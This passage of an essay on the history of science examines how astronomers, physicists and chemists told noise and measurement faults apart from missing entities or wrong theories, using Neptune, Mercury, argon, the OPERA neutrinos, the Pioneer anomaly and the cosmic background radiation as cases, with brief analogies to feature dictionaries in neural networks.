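# How sciences decided whether unexplained residuals meant noise or a wrong ontology, and what this implies for feature dictionaries in neural networks

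## Why can an unexplained residual not say by itself what is wrong?

A residual is the difference between an observation and the value that a theory or model gives for it. Even sciences with very good theories have residuals, and working out their causes has produced many discoveries. In 1831 the astronomer John Herschel described the procedure of estimating the effect of every known cause, subtracting it, and studying what remains, which he called a "residual phenomenon". The cause may be a slip in the arithmetic or something that forces scientists to revise their idea of what the world contains. It is hard to tell in advance which it is, as the cases of two planets show.

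In May 1840 the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote that Uranus was an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) from its calculated position and that the error was growing by 7 or 8 arcseconds a year (reprinted in *Le Verrier et l'astronomie des invisibles*, 2022). By 1846 the error exceeded two arcminutes. Two mathematicians, John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France, independently attributed the error to the pull of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune that September.

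Le Verrier then tried the same kind of explanation on Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. MacTutor's *12th September* records that on 12 September 1859 Le Verrier attributed the excess to a planet inside Mercury's orbit, which he named Vulcan, or to a belt of asteroids there. Neither exists. In 1915, Albert Einstein accounted for the excess with a new theory of gravity, general relativity.

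Part of any residual is noise, such as instrument error or chance variation, which carries no stable information about the system under study. Chance errors scatter, but the residuals for Uranus fell at every step in Adams's table in *Explication des irrégularités observées dans le mouvement d'Uranus*. The table gives observed minus calculated longitude at three-year steps from 1828 to 1840 as +10.8, −4.0, −20.8, −42.7 and −66.6 arcseconds.

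An anomaly is a residual that has survived checks for error and that the theory should explain but does not. The residuals in Uranus's motion did not qualify at first. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled tables of the planet's motion in 1821, could not reconcile sightings from before its discovery in 1781 with later ones. He left open whether the old observations were at fault or "some foreign and unperceived cause" was at work (quoted in Greg Mayer's essay on the episode), and he based his tables on the recent observations alone. Within a few years, the tables failed to match new observations too. Adams concluded that astronomers no longer had good reason to reject the old sightings, which, apart from the first, supported one another.

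An auxiliary assumption is anything besides the main theory that a prediction depends on, such as a list of the planets or the calibration of a telescope. An ontology is the set of kinds of things and relations that, according to a theory, make up its subject. Newton's ontology for the solar system consists of bodies with mass and the forces between them. It can include Neptune but not the curved space of general relativity.

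### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the general reason why a failed prediction does not identify its own cause. He published the claim in 1894, when, according to Brenner (1990), in *Holism a century ago*, it was new. Write T for the theory under test, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The argument then runs:

1. T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ together imply O.
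2. O turns out to be false.
3. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

Nothing in the third line favours one item over another. For Uranus, T was Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. The auxiliary assumptions included the list of known planets, their masses, the shape of Uranus's orbit, the corrections for the bending of light in the Earth's atmosphere, and the sufficient accuracy of a long approximate calculation. The two-arcminute error showed that at least one of these laws or assumptions was false, but not which one.

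Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* discusses an optics experiment that physicists had regarded as decisive. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann were right, two particular beams should interfere and produce alternating light and dark bands. He found no such bands and declared Neumann refuted. But Wiener's deduction also assumed that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis could be reconciled with the experiment by assuming that brightness measures average potential energy instead.

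Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

Duhem considered a falling weight whose acceleration, when measured carefully, is not quite constant. A physicist could build a new mechanics in which free fall has a varying acceleration, or keep the old mechanics and add air resistance. Everyone sensibly does the second, because the first would discard a large and successful system over one small discrepancy. But Duhem insisted that logic does not require this choice, and that the habit of protecting central principles has sometimes been a mistake. Physicists long attributed the diffraction of light (its slight spreading at edges) to some source of error, because they were certain that light travels in straight lines. Optics advanced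 rapidly once they gave up that principle. Duhem called the ability to judge when to give up a principle "good sense", and admitted that it was vague and that opposing camps would each claim to have it. Imre Lakatos, Thomas Kuhn and a number of Bayesian philosophers later looked for something more definite.

Duhem showed that physicists cannot locate the error by logic alone. It does not follow that they can always save the theory by finding a reasonable replacement for an auxiliary assumption, and in the case of Mercury nobody could.

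### Hempel's provisos

The philosopher Carl Hempel (1988) argued in *Provisoes* that scientists generally cannot list every assumption behind a prediction, although Duhem's schema gives the impression that a careful scientist could. If you break a bar magnet in two and hang the halves close together on long threads, you would expect from the theory of magnetism that they will swing into line. They will not if there is a strong external magnetic field or a draught, and the theory of magnetism cannot rule out a draught.

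A proviso, in Hempel's sense, is the usually unstated assumption that in the case at hand nothing affects the outcome except the factors already taken into account. Suppose an astronomer wants to predict the later state S₂ of a pair of stars from their earlier state S₁ and Newton's theory T. The inference has the form

(P and S₁ and T) → S₂,

where P is the proviso that, between the two times, only the forces already in the calculation act on the stars. That excludes friction, magnetism and the pressure of radiation, and Hempel mischievously added angelic and diabolic influences. P requires more than that the astronomer has used all the available evidence. It requires that S₁ contain the whole truth about the relevant circumstances, whether or not anyone knows it.

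Hempel's claim goes further than Duhem's. Duhem held that a large enough body of theory does imply observations, and that the difficulty is deciding which parts to blame when they fail to appear. Hempel argued that even a comprehensive body of theory implies no observations without a proviso, which belongs to the particular application and not to the theory. The philosopher Marc Lange later stated the problem as a dilemma, which Earman and Roberts quote. Many accepted laws are false if read without a proviso, since exceptions are easy to find, but they seem to be empty if read with an open-ended one ("provided that nothing interferes").

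Scientists avoid this emptiness by limiting what may count as interference. When the physicist Robert Millikan measured electric charges on oil drops and found only whole multiples of one smallest charge, his rival Felix Ehrenhaft reported smaller ones. Millikan suggested that dust on the drops, evaporation or a weakening battery might be responsible. These are specific, familiar kinds of interference, and an experimenter can check for each. Hempel thought this was typical, and that in ordinary periods scientists search only for kinds of disturbance that an accepted theory already recognizes. The policy is reasonable, since nobody knows how to shield an apparatus against a kind of influence that no theory describes. But it also means that the accepted ontology determines where scientists look, which is a problem if the ontology is wrong.

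The search succeeded for Uranus, and Hempel treated Neptune as the standard example of a failed proviso. George Smith's *Closing the Loop*, a study of three centuries of gravity research, argues that this was normal in astronomy. When astronomers compared calculation with observation, they were mostly testing "the rather brazen claim that every important force has been identified" rather than Newton's law.

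### Four diagnoses

In *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014), the astronomer Ofer Lahav and the philosopher Michela Massimi divide responses to anomalies into those that propose a new entity, such as Neptune, and those that propose a new theory, such as general relativity. Many residuals have required neither, so four diagnoses are more useful than two.

A residual may come from a fault in measurement or calculation. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb reported an unexplained drift, three times the probable error, in the nodes of Venus, the points where its orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit. The physicist Harold Jeffreys counted the drift against general relativity, which did not explain it. The drift disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the motion of Venus in the 1950s. According to Smith, Duncombe never established why.

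The theory may be sound but the inventory may lack an item of a kind the theory allows, as the list of known planets once lacked Neptune.

The list of things may also be right while a law or parameter is wrong. For decades astronomers searched for a "Planet X" beyond Neptune because Uranus still seemed to stray from its predicted orbit. Myles Standish of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory ended most of the interest in 1993. The New York Times (1993) reported that his analysis was the first to use the new value for Neptune's mass from Voyager 2's 1989 data. With that value and an adjusted orbit, the discrepancy disappeared.

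Finally, the theory may posit the wrong kinds of things. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Correcting the amount of phlogiston in charcoal could not have fixed their predictions, because there is no phlogiston. Hempel noted that it makes no sense to speak of provisos in such a case, because one cannot sensibly ask whether some further factor was disturbing the flow of a substance that does not exist.

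These diagnoses can overlap. The apparent evidence for Planet X came from a wrong parameter, Neptune's mass, but that value was wrong because earlier measurements were imprecise, so one could equally call it a measurement fault. The neutrino is also hard to classify. Some of the energy and momentum in beta decay, a form of radioactivity, appeared to go missing, and Niels Bohr was prepared to let the conservation laws fail. Wolfgang Pauli instead proposed an unseen particle, which experimenters detected in 1956. Lahav and Massimi reasonably count it as a new entity, but unlike Neptune, which was another planet, it was a new kind of particle.

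The Moon's motion left a residual that fits more than one category, however one draws the borders. Astronomers inferred from ancient eclipses that the Moon was slowly speeding up, by about 10 arcseconds a century on the usual reckoning. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace attributed this to a slow change in the shape of the Earth's orbit. Adams later extended the calculation and found that this change explained only about half of the effect. It took most of a century of work to show that tidal friction could explain the rest. The tides slow the Earth's rotation and also alter the Moon's real motion, which makes friction a missing force. But astronomers had been using the Earth's rotation as their clock, and a slowing clock makes the Moon appear to speed up, so friction also caused a measurement fault.

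Even Mercury is a less clear case than its reputation suggests. In the equation for the planet's orbit, general relativity adds one correction to Newton's law, about ten million times smaller than the Newtonian term, so it looks like a revised law. But the correction describes how the Sun's mass affects time and the geometry of space, an effect that had no place in Newton's ontology. The diagnoses are still useful despite their vague borders, because each leads people to do different work: recheck the instruments, search the sky, re-estimate the numbers or rebuild the theory.

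### Why size does not settle it

In Smith's account of gravity research, small residuals were generally a greater threat to the theory than large ones.

| Case | Unexplained part | What accounted for it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning of the Moon's orbit | half of the observed motion | a more complete calculation |
| Long-term drift of Saturn | up to 60 arcminutes | Jupiter's pull, calculated more completely |
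| Position of Uranus | about 2 arcminutes by the mid-1840s | a new planet |
| Advance of Mercury's perihelion | 43 arcseconds a century | a new theory of gravity |

The Moon's orbit turns slowly in space, and Newton's calculation gave only half the observed rate. Newton seems at one point to have suspected the Earth's magnetism. Alexis Clairaut found the same shortfall in the 1740s and at first proposed an extra term in the law of gravity. In 1749 he discovered that he had stopped the calculation too early and that further terms supplied the missing half. The same residual had prompted three different diagnoses, and the correct one required no change to the physics. Mercury's residual of 43 arcseconds was proportionally much smaller, about 7.5% of its perihelion advance after correcting for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis.

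A residual many times larger than the expected error is unlikely to be random noise. Newcomb, for example, put Mercury's at 29 times the probable error. But size does not distinguish between the other possible causes. A truncated calculation, an overlooked planet and a false law can each produce an error of any size, because the size depends on how strongly the prediction responds to the faulty assumption, not on how fundamental that assumption is.

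Smith points out that if Newton's theory is exact, any systematic residual left by a correct calculation must come from something physical that the calculation omitted. This gave astronomers an advantage over people who fit curves to data, where residuals can just as well come from the mathematical form chosen for the curve. A feature dictionary is a learned list of directions in a neural network's activation space (the space of the lists of numbers that one layer produces), such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Because the dictionary starts out as a fit, researchers have to ask whether its residual is noise, entries they have yet to find, badly estimated directions, or a sign that the network does not represent things as sums of directions at all.

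## How did scientists tell a measurement fault from a real effect?

Before scientists search for a new planet or rewrite a law, they have to rule out the least drastic of the four diagnoses, a fault in the measurement or the calculation. Two residuals turned out to be real effects. Nitrogen taken from air weighed slightly more than expected, which led to the discovery of argon, and a faint excess of radio noise turned out to be radiation from the early universe. Two other residuals, the slightly excessive slowing of the Pioneer spacecraft and the apparent faster-than-light travel of neutrinos (very light particles that pass easily through rock), had ordinary causes.

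| Residual | Size | Stated error or scatter | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight of nitrogen from air | 11 milligrams in 2.3 grams | up to 1.6 milligrams between methods | argon |
| Excess antenna temperature | 3.5 kelvins | 1.0 kelvin | radiation from the early universe |
| Pioneer's extra deceleration | 8.74 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² | 1.33 × 10⁻¹⁰ m/s² | uneven heat radiation |
| Early arrival of neutrinos | 60.7 nanoseconds | about 10 nanoseconds | mainly a badly connected cable |

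Statistics alone would have been a poor guide in these cases. The radio excess was real but only 3.5 times its stated error, while the neutrino anomaly was about 6 times its stated error and the Pioneer anomaly 6.6 times. A stated error covers only the sources of error that the experimenters know about, so a high ratio does not rule out a fault they don't know about.

### Nitrogen: enlarging the discrepancy

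In 1892 the English physicist Lord Rayleigh measured the density of nitrogen, which he prepared by removing the oxygen from air in two ways. In one, he passed the air over red-hot copper, which takes up oxygen. In the other, he first bubbled the air through ammonia, so that the oxygen burned with the ammonia's hydrogen. The ammonia method gave nitrogen about one part in a thousand lighter. In *Density of Nitrogen* (1892), a letter to Nature, Rayleigh asked chemists for suggestions.

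The most obvious explanation for the discrepancy was an impurity in one of the gases. Leftover oxygen could have made the copper-method gas too heavy, but it would have had to make up about 1% of the gas, and a chemical test found none. Hydrogen could have made the ammonia-method gas too light, so Rayleigh added hydrogen to the heavier gas before the final purification to see whether his apparatus would remove it. The gas's density did not change, because hot copper oxide in the apparatus burned the hydrogen away. In a later version of the test, he added enough hydrogen to lower the weight by about 4% if it had remained, several times the original discrepancy, and again saw no effect.

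Rayleigh then made the discrepancy bigger. In *Argon*, an 1895 lecture, he said that most people try to get rid of a discrepancy, but "what one ought to do is to magnify" it. In the ammonia method, only about a seventh of the nitrogen came from the ammonia, and the rest came from air. When he used pure oxygen instead of air, all of the nitrogen came from ammonia, and the discrepancy grew about fivefold, to half a per cent. This suggested that the discrepancy depended on the source of the nitrogen.

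So Rayleigh varied the source and the purification separately. He removed the oxygen from air with hot copper, with hot iron and with a cold iron compound, and the same glass globe held 2.3103, 2.3100 and 2.3102 grams of nitrogen. Nitrogen from nitric oxide, nitrous oxide, ammonium nitrite and urea weighed between 2.2985 and 2.3001 grams. Rayleigh and Ramsay (1895), in *Argon, a New Constituent of the Atmosphere*, also purified some of the ammonium nitrite gas without hot metals, and got the same weight as with them. (William Ramsay was a chemist who had joined the investigation.)

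One of the two kinds of nitrogen had to be a mixture. Rayleigh at first suspected that the chemical kind contained some molecules split into single atoms, which would make it lighter. Single atoms should recombine, so he stored a sample for eight months and weighed it again, but it had not become any heavier. The remaining explanation was an unknown heavy gas in the air. Henry Cavendish had looked for one in 1785 by using electric sparks to combine atmospheric nitrogen with oxygen, and a small bubble, at most 1/120 of the nitrogen, did not combine. Rayleigh repeated this with much stronger sparks, and Ramsay absorbed the nitrogen with hot magnesium. Both were left with an inert gas about 20 times as dense as hydrogen, and its spectrum contained lines that matched no known substance.

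The treatment might have created the gas, so they ran chemical nitrogen through the same process. Three litres of it left 3.3 cubic centimetres of gas, where atmospheric nitrogen would have left about 30. Air that had leaked in and argon dissolved in the water could account for that small amount. They also took nitrogen out of air by combining it with magnesium, released it again, and found that it now weighed as little as chemical nitrogen. Finally, they drew air slowly through porous clay tobacco pipes, whose walls let light gases escape faster than heavy ones. In the better version of the apparatus, nitrogen prepared from the small part of the air that reached the end was over 3 milligrams heavier than usual. The pipes separate gases by density without any chemical reaction, so this was strong evidence that the heavy gas was already in the air.

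### Early neutrinos: many repetitions, one clock

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, which ran an underground detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, were arriving too soon. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that neutrinos in the CNGS beam arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have over the 730 kilometres, a trip of about 2.4 milliseconds. The team offered no theoretical interpretation and said it would keep looking for an unknown source of error.

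A supernova seen in 1987 gave physicists good reason to doubt OPERA's result. Its neutrinos reached the Earth at almost the same time as its light, whereas at OPERA's excess speed they would have arrived roughly four years earlier. But those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so an effect that grew with energy was still conceivable. The OPERA team split its own events into two groups, below and above 20 GeV (a unit of particle energy). The lower-energy group was early by 53 nanoseconds and the higher-energy group by 67, each with a statistical error of about 18. These results showed no clear trend with energy, but could not exclude one.

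The team also found no significant difference in the result between day and night, between seasons, or between stronger and weaker beams. The most worrying part of the method was the statistical fit. CERN produced the neutrinos with pulses of protons that lasted 10.5 microseconds, so nobody could say when a particular neutrino had set out, and the team had to fit the pattern of arrivals to the shape of the pulses. In October and November 2011 CERN therefore sent proton bunches about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart. The team could now match each of 20 neutrinos to its own bunch, and the neutrinos still arrived early.

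This ruled out the statistical fit as the cause. But the old and new measurements used the same clock at Gran Sasso, which received its time signal from the surface through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre. In 2006 and 2007, the team had measured the delay in that link as about 40,996 nanoseconds, with an error of 1 nanosecond. When it measured the delay again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer.

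By mid-February 2012 the team had found the cause, an optical cable that was not properly connected. Less light reached the receiver, so the electrical signal rose more slowly and triggered the underground clock late. The clock was therefore behind, and the neutrinos' recorded arrival times were too early. Reconnecting the cable cut the delay from 41,069 to 40,994 nanoseconds. The team could also reproduce the fault by screwing the connector in wrongly, which added about 74 nanoseconds.

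The checks also showed that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast, which made some events look late by up to 74 nanoseconds and hid part of the cable's effect.

The bad connection mattered only if it was present while the data were being collected. Cosmic-ray particles, which reach the detector independently of CERN's beam, helped to date the fault to between August 2008 and December 2011, a period that covered all the neutrino data. With both corrections, the neutrinos were early by 6.5 nanoseconds, with a statistical error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light. The short-bunch events gave −1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS*, had meanwhile timed neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector, and their result agreed with the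 corrected one.

Repeating a measurement tests only what changes between runs. Rayleigh changed the copper, the iron and the source of the gas. OPERA changed the beam and the analysis before it rechecked the fibre, so those repeats could not reveal the faulty connection. OPERA's error budget could not reveal it either, because the entry for the fibre was based on a good measurement made before the connection went bad.

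### Pioneer: a pattern from the instrument

Pioneer 10 and 11 left for the outer solar system in the early 1970s. Engineers tracked their speed through the Doppler shift of their radio signals, and the calculations matched the data only if both craft had a small extra acceleration towards the Sun. Many physicists took it as a sign that gravity departs from the inverse-square law at large distances. Others suspected that the spacecraft's own heat caused it. Repeated analyses of the tracking data confirmed the acceleration but could not separate these explanations, since a push from the spacecraft would appear in every analysis. Having two spacecraft did not help much either, because they shared a design.

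Heat can push a spacecraft because radiation carries momentum. If Q is the heat power, m the craft's mass and c the speed of light, the acceleration is

a = η Q / (m c),

where η is 1 if all the heat leaves in a single direction and 0 if it leaves evenly. For a craft of roughly 250 kilograms, the anomaly would need only about 65 watts directed away from the Sun. Pioneer 10's plutonium generators gave off about 2,580 watts in 1972, so a slight unevenness would be enough.

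The two explanations predicted different patterns. A failure of the law of gravity should produce a pull towards the Sun, which should not weaken as the spacecraft's power supply ran down. A push from heat should fade as the power supply ran down, and should act along the spacecraft's spin axis, which generally pointed at the Earth. The direction was hard to determine because the Earth and the Sun look close together from so far away. But a longer set of recovered tracking data fitted an acceleration that declined over time better than a constant one.

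Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012), in *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, then calculated how large the push should be. They rebuilt Pioneer 10 as a computer model with about 3,300 surface elements, working from old blueprints, and fed in the power readings that the craft had sent home. They checked the model against its recorded temperatures. Separately, they fitted the tracking data with two unknown values of η, one for the generators and one for the electronics:

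| | η, generators | η, electronics |
|---|---|---|
| From the thermal model | 0.0104 | 0.406 |
| From the tracking data | 0.0144 | 0.480 |

The thermal model gave about 80% of the push inferred from the tracking data. The modeled push also faded at a similar rate, with a half-life of 36.9 ± 6.7 years against 28.8 ± 2.0 in the tracking data. Both half-lives are much shorter than plutonium's 88 years, as expected if much of the push came from the electronics, whose power fell faster than the plutonium decayed.

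The missing 20% was within the total uncertainty of 26%. Nearly all of that uncertainty came from the paint on the generators, because nobody knew how decades in space had changed the way it gave off heat. The other errors came to only 8%. So the paper showed that no significant anomaly remained, which is weaker than showing that heat accounts for all of it. Turyshev and colleagues suggested a laboratory test of the paint, which could reduce the uncertainty. Still, the heat had to push the spacecraft to some extent whatever the truth about gravity, and once they had calculated that push, little was left for new physics to explain.

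For anyone using Pioneer to test gravity, the spacecraft was the instrument, so the push on it counted as a measurement fault, though it was also a real force missing from the calculation. It produced a residual with a stable size, a direction and a slow decline. A pattern in the errors of a feature dictionary may likewise come from the fitting method rather than the network.

### Radio noise: a budget with something left over

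Around the time Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson began using a 20-foot horn antenna at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, radio astronomers usually measured a source by comparing it with a nearby patch of empty sky. That comparison cancels any noise that comes equally from every direction. Penzias and Wilson instead compared the sky with a reference source cooled by liquid helium, which let them measure the total noise, including this uniform noise.

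Engineers express radio noise as the temperature of a body that would emit the same amount. Penzias and Wilson (1965), in *A Measurement of Excess Antenna Temperature at 4080 Mc/s*, measured 6.7 kelvins of noise with the antenna pointing straight up. They attributed 2.3 to the atmosphere and 0.9 to losses in the antenna and radiation from the ground, which left 3.5 ± 1.0 kelvins unexplained.

They tested each entry in this budget. They tilted the antenna so that it pointed through more air, and worked out the atmosphere's share from how quickly the noise rose. They cleaned and realigned the joints between the antenna's parts and covered most of its seams with aluminium tape, which made no observable difference. To measure the radiation leaking in from the ground, they placed a small transmitter at ten spots around the antenna and turned the antenna through a full circle each time. The leakage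 was less than 0.1 kelvin. Ordinary radio telescopes picked up far more from the ground, according to *and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (Physics Today, 1978). They also pointed the antenna at New York City and removed a pair of pigeons from it, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, and neither step changed the noise.

The excess was the same in every direction, was unpolarized, and did not change between July 1964 and April 1965. That counted against the city, the Milky Way and the seasons as explanations, but a constant fault inside the antenna would have looked the same. Evidence from other instruments helped with this problem. Earlier measurements at two other frequencies had not ruled out a background of similar size. At a much lower frequency, other astronomers had found a minimum of 16 kelvins, far less than the noise expected there if known types of radio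 source had produced the 3.5-kelvin excess.

Penzias and Wilson had established an excess of noise and ruled out many causes, but they had no explanation of their own. Robert Dicke and his colleagues at Princeton proposed in a companion letter that the noise was radiation left over from a hot, dense early universe. If so, the radiation should have a thermal spectrum, and later measurements at other wavelengths confirmed that it did, with a temperature of about 2.7 kelvins.

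Astronomers had an independent check years earlier, when they inferred a temperature of 2.3 kelvins from molecules in interstellar space without using a radio antenna. *Discovery of the CMB*, a history of the subject, quotes a standard 1950 textbook that gave the figure but said it had "a very restricted meaning". Hardly anyone had a reason to follow it up without a theory that linked the molecules to the universe's past.

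### Real effects and threatened theories

Argon was a real gas missing from the list of air's components, and it required no change to the laws Rayleigh had used to weigh gases. But measurements of the speed of sound in argon suggested that it consisted of single atoms, which gave it an atomic weight that seemed to have no place in the periodic table of 1895. Rayleigh and Ramsay considered whether it might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule. That would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, and Ramsay's measurements stayed below 20. Turco and Cerruti, in *The facts were too much for us*, argue that argon's properties added to difficulties that physics and chemistry already had.

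Argon posed only a brief problem for the periodic table. Ramsay proposed that it belonged to a whole family of elements missing from the table, and the annotated collection *Elements and Atoms* recounts that he was right. He and his co-workers soon isolated other members, and chemists added a column to the table without changing its organizing principle.

The radio noise posed no problem for antenna theory, but it did for the steady state theory of the universe, which the astronomer Fred Hoyle had helped to create. In that theory, the universe has always looked much as it does now, so there was no hot early period to leave radiation behind. Wilson had learned his cosmology from Hoyle, and he recalled in his memoir, *Detection at Bell Laboratories*, that he had rather liked the theory.

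## Why did the same reasoning find Neptune and fail for Mercury?

Urbain Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Uranus and later about Mercury. He trusted the observations, kept Newton's law and looked for matter that the calculation had left out. Observers found Neptune on the first night they looked where he told them to, and astronomers then found its effects elsewhere in the solar system. Each proposal for Mercury also implied something that observations contradicted. Astronomers took more than fifty years to establish this, and even then they could not tell whether the law was wrong or they had overlooked something else.

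### From the errors of Uranus to a place in the sky

*The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) reviews several other explanations that astronomers had considered for Uranus's unexplained motion. A comet might have struck the planet around the time of its discovery, but a single collision could not explain why the orbit kept changing. A thin medium might have slowed Uranus, or a massive moon might have pulled on it, but neither idea matched the positions recorded over more than a century.

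Some astronomers also suspected the law of gravity. In the 1820s Friedrich Bessel suggested that gravity might act with different strength on different bodies, but according to Lahav and Massimi, experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s. Others wondered whether the inverse-square law might fail at Uranus's great distance from the Sun. Le Verrier never took this seriously, because Newton's law had passed every earlier test.

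Astronomers could look for an unseen planet if someone worked out where it was. Normally an astronomer starts with a planet's mass and orbit and calculates its pull on its neighbours. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams had to work backwards from the errors to the planet. They could not take Uranus's orbit as known, since astronomers had fitted it to positions that the unseen planet had disturbed. A modern version of the problem has seven unknowns: the new planet's period, its mass, the date when Uranus passed it, and four numbers for the orbit Uranus would have had if left alone.

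The errors could not fix all of these. The pull of a planet depends on its mass divided by the square of its distance, so a heavy planet far away has much the same effect as a lighter one closer in. Both men therefore took a starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets:

a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here a is the distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The rule did not follow from Newton's theory, but it had fitted Uranus and the asteroids. For the next planet out it gives 38.8 AU, about twice the distance of Uranus. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes Le Verrier asking whether a planet at twice Uranus's distance from the Sun, in the plane of the Earth's orbit, could cause the irregularities. He then looked for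 the orbit and mass that left the smallest errors.

In June 1846 Le Verrier announced a longitude of 325° for the start of 1847, give or take about 10°. At the end of August he published an improved position and added that the planet should look like a small disc in a good telescope. His letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, looked for a disc without success. They checked the stars in the area one by one against a new chart and found one that was missing from it. By the next night it had moved. Neptune's longitude was 326°57′, and Le Verrier had predicted 325°58′, an error of just under a degree, or about twice the width of the full Moon.

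James Challis in Cambridge had already recorded Neptune in August without recognizing it. When he compared his star lists for two nights, he stopped after 39 entries because he was satisfied that his method worked, but Neptune was the 49th. A failed search therefore proved little about whether a planet existed, which also matters for Mercury.

Adams did not publish until after the discovery, and his predictions spanned more than 20°. Neither he nor Le Verrier got the orbit right, as the figures below show. The masses come from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) and the rest from Krajnović.

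| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.11 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Eccentricity (0 for a circle) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce declared that Neptune was not the predicted planet and that Galle had found it by "a happy accident". For a while he even denied that Neptune was responsible for the errors in Uranus's predicted positions. He changed his mind after he worked out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, Triton. With that mass, Neptune accounted for the errors, including the one for the 1690 sighting of Uranus, which had fitted Le Verrier's and Adams's calculations worst.

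Luck played a part in finding Neptune, but the discovery was not an accident. Uranus had overtaken Neptune in about 1821, in the middle of the period covered by good observations. The errors in Uranus's predicted positions therefore contained a lot of information about where Neptune was in those decades, and much less about the rest of its orbit. Both predicted orbits for Neptune were too large on average, but they were also elongated, so in 1846 they put the planet 32 or 33 AU from the Sun, close to its real position.

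The errors also understated Neptune's effect. A modern analysis that Krajnović describes puts the effect at almost 550 arcseconds, whereas the errors at the time were between 50 and 100. Astronomers had fitted a slightly wrong orbit to Uranus, and that orbit absorbed most of the effect.

In Smith's view, seeing Neptune as a disc through the telescope did more than the calculations to establish that the cause was a planet. Astronomers soon found that the French astronomer Lalande had recorded Neptune as a star in 1795, which gave them fifty years of its orbit. They also found that Neptune caused small disturbances in Saturn's motion that nobody had noticed. Smith calls a source "robust" when it has effects beyond the one that led astronomers to propose it.

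### What could be turning Mercury's orbit?

Seen from the Earth, Mercury's perihelion advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. Most of this comes from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. In 1895, Simon Newcomb subtracted the wobble and was left with 575.1 arcseconds. The pull of the other planets accounted for 531.7 of these, which left 43.4 unexplained.

In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained advance of Mercury's perihelion at 38 arcseconds a century. He used records of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun between 1661 and 1848, because the planet's position is easiest to establish then. Newcomb added six later crossings and got 43 in 1882. The evidence was delicate, because an advance of 43 arcseconds a century in the perihelion shifts the planet's position at the crossings by only about 9 arcseconds a century.

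In 1859, the year Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, an amateur astronomer named Lescarbault announced that he had seen such a planet. Nobody could find it again. Vulcan would have been hard to see so close to the Sun, but anything heavy enough to turn Mercury's orbit would also disturb Venus and the Earth. When Newcomb reviewed the possibilities in 1895, he found no single planet or ring of planets that fit all the inner orbits. He also thought that a planet that heavy could not have gone unseen for so long.

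Another possibility was that the Sun is slightly flattened. A bulge at its equator would alter its gravitational pull and make Mercury's orbit rotate. But a bulge large enough to explain the discrepancy would be measurable in the Sun's outline, and measurements had excluded it.

In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the law instead. Suppose that gravity weakens with distance as 1/r²⁺ᵟ, where δ is a very small number. Newton had already worked out what follows from such a change. On a nearly circular orbit, the angle from one perihelion to the next is

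360° / √(1 − δ)

If δ is zero, the planet returns to its perihelion after exactly one turn, and the orbit keeps the same orientation. If δ is 0.00000016, the planet travels about a tenth of an arcsecond further before reaching perihelion. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so the shift adds up to 43 arcseconds in that time.

Hall chose δ to fit Mercury, but the same δ had to hold for everything that moves under gravity, so his proposal was not an ad hoc repair. It implied smaller advances for Venus, the Earth and Mars, all within the uncertainties of the time. Newcomb used the correction in his tables of the planets, which had to be accurate whether or not anyone could explain the advance.

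The proposal failed for the Moon. The Moon circles the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so by the same formula its orbit should turn roughly an extra 140 arcseconds in that time. In 1903 the mathematician Ernest Brown, who was working on a new theory of the Moon's motion, announced that δ could be at most 0.00000004, a quarter of what Hall needed.

### How close did Seeliger come?

In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger made the last serious Newtonian proposal, suggesting that the gravity of thinly spread matter around the Sun might turn Mercury's orbit. Astronomers thought this matter reached as far as the orbit of Mars, and they attributed to it the zodiacal light, a faint glow around the Sun that anyone could see on a clear night. The proposal was the least exotic of the Newtonian ones because it needed neither an undiscovered planet nor a new law, but nobody knew how much matter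 there was or where it lay.

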